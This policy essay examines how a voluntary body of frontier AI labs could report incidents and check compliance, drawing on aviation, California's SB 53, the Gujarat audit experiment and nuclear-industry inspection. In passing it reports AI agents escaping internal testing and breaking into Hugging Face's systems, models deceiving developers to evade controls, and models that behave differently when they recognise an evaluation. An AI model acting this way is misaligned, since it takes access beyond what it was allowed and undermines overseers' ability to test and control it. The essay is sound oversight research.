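The FMF's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting. In the FMF's terms, companies share information voluntarily and continually, in several directions, to prevent future harm. An incident report is a formal notice, usually required by law, to a government authority about a specific event that has already happened.

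Companies may stop sharing information if doing so exposes them to penalties. If a lab that tells its rivals about an odd test result must also file an official report, its lawyers may advise it to keep quiet. The FMF would therefore reserve formal reports for events above a defined threshold and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also warned that definitions that are too broad would produce so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find.

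These are reasonable concerns, but the FMF's approach would let each lab decide which near misses to disclose. As a compromise, members of a self-governing body could promise to report every near miss of certain kinds to the body, and the body could promise not to penalise them for what they reported.

### Publicity and candour

Publicity gives outsiders leverage over a lab. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and the group said the company had not done so. The Midas Project could make this accusation without access to the models by comparing OpenAI's commitment with what the company had published.

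Public accounts of incidents also attract free expert help. Arnold and Llerena (2026) noted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors helped to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the most useful questions came from people outside government.

But disclosure can hurt a lab. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, blaming it on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The complaint concerns the safeguards, not the disclosure, and Hugging Face had already made the breach public. Still, a lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer to say nothing about an escape no victim has noticed. Arnold and Llerena expect labs that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than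 labs that don't.

A lab can also disclose an incident while limiting what outsiders learn about it. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behaviour. But it restricted them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, Mission Local reported.

Suppose the body's members have 50 near misses in a year. They might report only 5 if the body published each report under the lab's name, and 40 if it kept the names confidential. The public could hold particular labs responsible for the 5, but the body would have a much better chance of spotting a common cause among the 40.

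The body could publicly name the lab whenever an incident affected someone outside it, since the victim might reveal the incident anyway. It could keep near misses confidential unless the lab missed a deadline for fixing the cause. A lab would then have a reason to fix the cause on time, though one that expected to miss the deadline might not report the near miss at all.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

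American aviation has had a confidential reporting system for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. The crew told their company, but the company had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021).

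The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, wanted to collect such warnings. It recognised that its power to punish would discourage reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, to run the system, because NASA had expertise in aviation but could not take away a pilot's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. NASA designed it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, according to *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for the system.

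Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. The sender's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. Analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip as proof that the person filed a report, and keep no copy. Before adding the account to a public database, they remove details that could identify the people or companies involved. Reports of accidents and crimes are not kept confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

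The FAA encourages reporting by offering limited immunity. According to *These are the times for all good pilots*, an article by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, the agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally imposes no penalty if the pilot reported the event within ten days and the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal. A pilot who accidentally strays into restricted airspace can therefore usually avoid suspension by reporting it.

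The ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it opened. In an older article by the news outlet InvestigateWest, Linda Connell, then the system's director, said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. They fully processed only 20 percent, and the system's funding had been flat since 1997. The reports help NASA find hazards but can't show how common those hazards are, because nobody knows how many people don't report them.

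An AI body would have trouble matching the anonymity of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who reports to the ASRS is one of hundreds of thousands, but if a body with six members described an unusual incident, many readers would guess which lab it came from. The body might have to delay publication or combine several incidents into a general warning.

A private body also could not offer the same immunity as the FAA. Like the FAA, it could waive its own penalties, but it could not stop a lawsuit or an investigation by a state attorney general. Labs would know this when deciding how much to put in writing.

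Reports from individual employees would come closest to the aviation model, since a lab may have thousands of staff who could file them. California law protects certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company about a serious danger. A private body isn't on that list, so members would have to promise not to punish staff who contacted it.

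SAFA would also need a neutral organisation to collect these reports. If it both received them and penalised members, it would have the problem that the FAA avoided by having NASA collect reports. SAFA could pay a university or non-profit to do this and pass on only anonymous findings. The arrangement can work outside aviation, as NASA has also run a confidential reporting system for American railways under agreements between their regulator and the rail companies.

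### What California already requires

Many frontier labs already have to report some information by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four main disclosures from these developers.

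| What the developer discloses | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Reviewed yearly, with material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days | The public |
| A summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
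| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | The same office, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report an incident or to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They generally have to describe what they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. A self-governing body could adopt the same rule, which would let labs protect trade secrets but make it harder to hide a bad result by calling it a trade secret.

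The public learns much less about incidents than about frameworks. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. Its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

That report may contain very little, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm:

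- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to injury or death.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

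Arnold and Llerena argued that the Hugging Face break-in may not have met the definition. Nobody was hurt, so only the part about deception could apply, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to complete their task. It was even harder to show that the break-in, which did limited financial damage, had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

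Even for an incident that meets the definition, the developer has to file only a short report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. LaRoche (2026) pointed out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a paper from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined how California was putting SB 53 into practice. It described the law as a critical first step that would produce evidence for later policies. It concluded that California still needed to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. The state also had to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to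 prioritise incident reports.

Eight days later, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a stronger law that would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopts the recommendations, a voluntary body will have fewer gaps to fill.

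### What a voluntary body could add

Near misses are the largest of those gaps. A body could require a report whenever a model gains access to a system without authorisation. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents at Anthropic. Staff could apply it without first settling whether a model had been deceptive or how much the risk of a catastrophe had risen. A duty to report should not depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, as Arnold and Llerena argued about the state laws.

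The body could ask a lab for a brief notice within three days of an event and a full account within sixty. The Frontier Model Forum warned that reports are unreliable when a short deadline makes a lab explain the cause before it has finished investigating. Two deadlines would let the body hear about the event quickly and still give the lab time to investigate.

The full account could answer questions that California's short form leaves open:

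- How long did the lab take to notice the incident, and how long to stop it?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- When did the lab tell the people affected?
- How secure was the test environment, and what has changed since?

Few of the answers would require proprietary information, although details of the test environment might have to stay confidential. Members could also agree to keep the relevant computer logs for a set period so that investigators could examine them later.

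SB 53 lets each developer design its own framework, so readers may struggle to compare two labs' reports. The body could also help by making every member use the same categories and publish its exceptions and overdue fixes. It would still need a way to check that members had told the truth.

### A specimen annual report

The figures below show what the body might publish after its second year. The labs and numbers are invented.

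| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs inside the body / outside it | 5 / 3 | 6 / 2 |
| Required reports filed on time | 48 of 60 | 66 of 72 |
| Incidents that affected outsiders | 4 | 5 |
| Of these, incidents that outsiders revealed first | 3 | 1 |
| Near misses reported in confidence | 22 | 61 |
| Members that reported no near misses | 3 | 1 |
| Median time before a lab noticed an incident | 19 days | 6 days |
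| Exceptions granted | 6 of 6 requests | 5 of 9 requests |
| Fixes overdue at the end of the year | 9 of 30 | 7 of 58 |
| Warnings sent to other members | 14, from 2 labs | 40, from 5 labs |
| Warnings that led another lab to change something | 5 | 22 |

The rise in near misses could mean that the labs had become more careless or more candid. They had probably become more candid, because the number of incidents that outsiders revealed first fell from three of four in the first year to one of five in the second. Members would find this number hard to manipulate, because victims and journalists can check it against what they know, but it can't include incidents that no outsider ever discovered.

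Other rows would show that the scheme had little effect in practice. In the first year the body granted every exception members requested, which suggests it did not examine the requests closely. Only two of the five labs sent warnings, so the other three benefited from the arrangement without contributing to it.

The report would also describe each incident that affected outsiders. An entry might record that Lab D's agents entered another company's server during a test in March, that the lab noticed after four days and told the company the next day, and that it fixed the flaw a week after the deadline. These details would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor.

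A second table would name the members.

| Lab | Reports on time | Incidents that affected outsiders | Exceptions granted | Overdue fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 12 of 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 12 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 11 of 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 11 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 8 of 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Lab F filed a third of its reports late and had the most overdue fixes, so it may look safer than Lab A on incidents only because it was worse at noticing its own failures. The body's staff would know whether Lab F was also the member that reported no near misses, but the confidentiality rule would bar them from telling the public.

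## Checking compliance without access to proprietary information

Members would supply most of the figures in the body's reports, so a lab could look safer than it is by leaving something out. Without seeing proprietary information, the body could read what labs publish, test released models from outside, require signed attestations and take reports from employees. It could also rely on assessors who see a lab's secrets under contract and pass on only their conclusions. The first three methods are cheaper and work well for duties that a lab performs in public, but only employees and assessors can reveal much about what happens inside.

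### Reading documents and testing released models

Using only public documents, a reader can compare a lab's safety policy with its model reports and their publication dates, and list anything missing, late or inconsistent. The Midas Project used this method when it accused OpenAI of omitting risk assessments it had committed to publish.

Vague policies make the method much weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies at between 8 and 34 percent. Many commitments were worded too loosely for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the vagueness was avoidable. The policies had become fuller by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, but some still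 lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Even a precise policy shows only what a lab chose to write. If the lab promises to monitor every AI agent working inside the company, a reader can't tell from the policy whether it does.

Tests of released models provide evidence that doesn't come from the lab. Anyone with an account can test a model for dangerous abilities or try to jailbreak it. If FAR.AI can break a model's safeguards for under $300, those safeguards are weak, even if the lab's records suggest otherwise. Testers also don't need the developer's cooperation. For example, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, done without the companies' involvement.

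Testing a released model also leaves evaluators freer to publish. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, they could publish tests of the deployed model without the company's approval, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They needed OpenAI's permission to publish anything they learned before release, which fell under a non-disclosure agreement. Early access can also be very short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

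A bad result from an outside test doesn't show what went wrong. The lab may have skipped its own tests, run them badly, or seen the danger and released the model anyway. A good result can mislead too, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2 percent of cases at the start of one stage of training and in over 20 percent by the end. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a lab that sees them in advance could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting the privacy of both sides.

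Outsiders can't test a model that a lab uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living and has been preparing to place staff inside labs, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the timing supports it, since OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing.

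### Attestations

A lab's head of security could sign a statement that since 1 January no more than 40 employees had been able to copy the full weights of its best model. The body would then know whom to hold responsible if the statement proved false, without learning anything that would help someone steal the weights.

Attestations help mainly because a careful officer will ask the staff whether the statement is true before signing it, and may discover that a control lapsed months ago. This can reveal neglect and honest mistakes, but an officer who is willing to lie can be caught only if the truth comes out some other way.

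Signed statements by company officers work only with specific standards, because almost anyone can sign a statement that security is "adequate". For example, OpenAI promised computing power for safety research in 2023. If the company had also agreed to have an officer sign a quarterly figure for the computing power provided, that officer would have had to report the shortfall or sign a false number.

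Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison. A private body can't threaten prison, so an officer of a member lab who signed a false compliance statement would mainly risk their reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit from customers or investors who had relied on it.

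### Reports from employees

Employees can report to the body in confidence about things that no public document shows, such as a test that managers cancelled or an alert that nobody read. The body can't confirm these allegations without access to the lab, so it would need to ask the lab for an explanation or send an assessor.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a breach. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has a 5 percent chance of reporting it and decides independently. If 20 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If only three know, it is about 14 percent. In practice the decisions are not independent, because a lab can silence everyone by punishing one person.

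Staff need to know what protection they have. Among the companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A body could easily require the others to do the same. It could also require members to exempt reports to the body from their confidentiality agreements, and tell staff in plain words which events count as breaches.

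### Assessors who see the secrets

Companies already let outsiders examine confidential information without letting them take it away. In American patent lawsuits, the other side's experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer but may not remove copies. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms inside the banks they inspect. A lab could take similar precautions with assessors by giving them company laptops, recording what they open and barring them from working for a competitor for some time afterwards.

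The body would receive only a finding, for example that Lab C had tested its model before release as the standard requires. The finding should also describe what the assessors examined, what they asked for and did not get, and how sure they are. Otherwise, the body could not tell how thoroughly they had looked before reporting "no problems found". An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, calls this role of assessors "laundering private evidence into sharable conclusions". It also separates producing facts, such as by trying to break into a lab's network, from weighing them. These tasks take such different skills that one assessor may not be able to do both.

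The Frontier Model Forum has warned that people use "audit" and similar words interchangeably. An evaluation usually measures what a model can do, red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and an audit compares a lab's conduct with a fixed standard. A lab that paid a few specialists to attack its model for a week could truthfully report an independent assessment, but the public might take it for an audit of the whole company. The Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes for such work, which are confirming safety claims, adding independence to the methods and supplementing the lab's expertise, and a lab could achieve all three without publishing the assessment.

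In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from the first, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level, which matched the best practice of January 2026, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. They judged the top two infeasible for now. A good assessor can therefore find mistakes and some lies, but can't yet guarantee that a determined lab has hidden nothing.

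Two assessments in 2026 placed outsiders inside a lab for the first time. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that access helps, since outsiders could not have looked for these weaknesses without it.

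The other assessment, by METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in, shows how much an assessment depends on its terms. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to remove almost any non-public information from the investigators' report.

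### Four duties compared

The table below shows which breaches each method could catch if the body required its members to publish a safety policy, test models before release, protect their weights and monitor models used only inside the company.

| Method | Publishing a policy | Testing before release | Securing weights | Monitoring internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A missing, late or weakened policy | A missing or late test report | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
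| Outside tests | Almost nothing | Dangers that the lab's report missed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Attestations | A policy that no officer will vouch for | Tests that staff forgot | Controls that lapsed | Gaps that an officer finds by asking |
| Employee reports | A policy that staff ignore | Cancelled tests, hidden results | Known weaknesses, a concealed theft | Agents that nobody monitors, ignored alarms |
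| Assessors under contract | Differences between policy and practice | Poor tests, altered records | Weak defences, if the team includes security specialists | Gaps in coverage, slow responses to alarms |

Checking whether a lab has published a policy takes little more than reading. Checking how it tests models before release benefits from several methods, because each can expose a different fault. Outside testers might find a dangerous ability that the lab missed, while an employee might report that the lab found one and did not disclose it.

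Security and internal monitoring are much harder to check from outside. A lab with poor security looks the same as one with good security until someone steals its weights, and even then the thief may keep the theft secret. Without assessors, the body would have to rely on officers to report honestly on both duties and on employees to take the risk of reporting violations.

### How much several weak checks can catch

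Several weak checks can be quite effective together. If each of ten independent checks has a 0.1 probability of catching a breach, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. With twenty checks it is about 88 percent.

This holds only if the checks are independent. Ten analysts who all read the same summary written by the lab will tend to be right or wrong together. If their judgments always match, ten analysts have the same 10 percent chance of catching a violation as one.

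It also fails if none of the checks examine the place where the breach occurs. Each check then has zero probability of catching the breach, however many checks there are. Suppose that half of all serious breaches involve models used only inside labs, and that all ten checks examine only released models. The checks would catch about 33 percent of all serious breaches, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above 50 percent.

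Suppose an attestation has a 10 percent chance of exposing a breach in internal monitoring, employees have a 20 percent chance and an assessor has a 50 percent chance. Together they catch it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64 percent. Without the assessor, the figure falls to 28 percent, and extra reading or outside testing would not make up the difference.

A clean record can therefore be strong evidence of compliance or no evidence at all. Suppose the public thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is in breach, and then ten checks find nothing. If the checks together had a 65 percent chance of catching the breach and never accuse an innocent lab, the chance of a breach falls to about 13 percent. If they could not have detected the breach, it stays at 30 percent. A report that listed "ten checks, no problems" would look the same in both cases, so the body should publish what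 each check could have detected.

More checks also produce more false accusations. If each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach, ten independent checks have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one such error. The body would need to let a lab respond before publishing a finding against it.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The 50 percent in that example assumes that the assessor wants to find the breach, which may not be true if the lab chooses and pays the assessor. Even without making threats, the lab can respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else next time. If the contract is worth $3 million a year and the assessor expects to keep it for five years, a harsh report could cost the assessor $15 million.

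But assessors also have a reason to be strict, since one that misses an obvious failure may lose other clients. This incentive works only if clients want accurate reports. A lab whose insurer or investors will study the report may want an accurate one, but a lab that only needs a certificate may prefer an assessor known to be lenient.

AI has few outside evaluators, and some depend on the industry. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe their models' tests. Developers carried out 68 percent of these evaluations. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such organisations, amid many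 questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest. Since 1996 the state had required such plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the measurements properly, and many auditors evidently skipped some of them. Regulators, auditors and plant operators all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

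Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
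- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks confirmed their readings.

Near the end, the agency also back-checked some plants under the old system. There, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives and not a shortage of honest auditors.

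The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Gujarat's rules for auditing plants had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, nearly three in ten audits were false. Rotating assessors and threatening to disqualify them probably won't achieve much if labs still choose and pay them and nobody repeats their assessments.

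Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment didn't measure how much each one contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

A body of AI labs could copy most of the design. Members would pay into a pool, and the body would choose each lab's assessor by lot and pay the assessor a flat fee. It could let a lab reject one name, in case an assessor had ties to a competitor. A second team would repeat a fifth of the work. If an assessor softened ten findings, the second team would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of re-examining at least one of them.

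However, two teams can compare results only if they measure the same thing in the same way. They can do that with smoke from a chimney or a fixed set of tests run on a saved copy of a model, but not easily with a judgement about whether a lab's managers take safety seriously. If only a few organisations are qualified, an assessor might also hesitate to embarrass another that will check its work next year. Honest reports would probably change a lab's behaviour less if the body could only publish them, whereas the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

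### Conditions for embedded evaluators

After the incidents of 2026, several chief executives offered outsiders much deeper access. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a permanent team of outside reviewers, with desks, company laptops and the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. People in the field call such outsiders embedded evaluators.

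More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on 18 September about what would make such arrangements credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No lab owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes a payment depend on their findings.
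- Each lab hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they may say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the lab's board. The lab has a limited time to remove only a few kinds of sensitive information.
- The lab does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
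- Evaluators get the same access as the lab's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except to customers' and other outsiders' data.

These conditions allow a lab to pay its evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat auditors' fees didn't formally depend on the result either, but plants could choose a different auditor the following year. The condition about secure funding addresses this problem, though a funding pool run by the body would do so more reliably.

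The early assessments fell short of several conditions. A single METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and OpenAI could redact far more than a few kinds of sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, which let a lab stop publication altogether. Such a clause may persuade a nervous lab to take part, but it also distorts what the public sees, because labs can block bad reports while good ones are published.

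This kind of access can also weaken the evaluator's independence. Someone who works beside a lab's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions or want a job there. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's colleagues outside the lab review the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum itself describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement for them.

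### Whether labs act on what evaluators find

An accurate finding is useful only if someone acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models.

The public record contains little evidence of how AI companies respond to the findings of third-party evaluations. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. It also found effects on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved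 binding action.

Labs may well have fixed more than 25 of the 179 problems. A company can fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the problem. Anthropic, for example, acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings. The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a lab has acted on a problem, which is itself a weakness for a body that depends on open reporting.

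The body could deal with much of this by requiring a lab, within 60 days of a serious finding, to publish whether it accepts the finding and when it will fix the problem, or why it will not. The lab could describe a security flaw in general terms until it had repaired it. The assessor would then confirm the repair, because otherwise the only evidence of it would be the lab's own statement.

### What the Joint Commitment's auditors could establish

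The external auditors that six companies promised to hire by 31 December could learn far more than anyone can from public documents. With good access, they could check whether a company's controls exist, whether those controls work as staff describe and whether staff fixed the faults found in earlier checks. They could also find weaknesses the company doesn't know about, as METR did at Anthropic, and report them to the board.

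The accord's audits are less likely to convince anyone outside the company, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The Gujarat auditors at least had to send their reports to the regulator, while the accord requires only a report to the company's own board and doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditors' work. Illinois has gone somewhat further by requiring large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance with its AI law each year, though the developers still hire the auditors.

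Under the deadlines, companies also need not adopt minimum internal standards until a month after they hire an auditor, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no fixed standards to audit against. Once the standards are in place, the auditor can report that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are lax.

The companies could make the audits much more informative without revealing any secrets by publishing each auditor's contract terms, including which systems the auditor may examine, what the company may redact, and who can end the contract. SAFA's planners already intend it to certify auditors, and it could assign and pay them too. Until a company publishes at least the terms, outsiders have little reason to trust its auditor's approval more than the company's own statement.

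## Inspection with full access and secret results: nuclear power

American nuclear operators let inspectors from other power companies see almost everything in their plants, and the inspectors keep the results from the public. A limited AI body would instead publish its reports but not see its members' secrets. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs the inspections, has a better reputation than most industry bodies, but it has always worked alongside a government agency that can shut down a reactor.

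### The founding of INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO says that every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously. The statement appears in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO now has 22 members.

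*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes INPO's early years. Rees found that before the 1979 accident, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The companies learned from the accident that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them, hence the book's title. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Many of its early staff also came from the navy, which had been running reactors under strict discipline since the 1950s, so they already knew what a well-run reactor looked like.

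INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member companies. An advisory council of outsiders has no vote, so the public has less say than it does at FINRA. Most of INPO's budget of about $110 million comes from members' dues, which are based on how many plants and reactors each member owns. INPO can therefore match industry salaries, which government inspectorates often can't.

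### An inspection step by step

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers borrowed for that one inspection, and they could not come from the company being inspected.

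The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or two writing up its findings. Inspectors watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, observed a real start-up or shutdown. They also examined maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training, and judged whether managers put safety first. INPO compares plants with its own standards, which often go beyond the law, and discourages inspectors from working through a checklist.

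INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Its team presents the results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, often with blunt impressions that are too subjective for the written report. In 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, between 40 and 50 percent had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies often lent staff to the weaker company to help it improve.

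The company must correct the problems, and INPO checks that it has. If the company does too little, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also tells the company what it should report to the NRC. If the company has broken a federal rule and does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

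Suspension is a serious threat because of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies jointly own, insures their plants against damage. A company that leaves INPO has to show NEIL that it has arranged equally good oversight, and the National Commission reported that none had ever tried. NEIL also charges less to insure plants with top grades.

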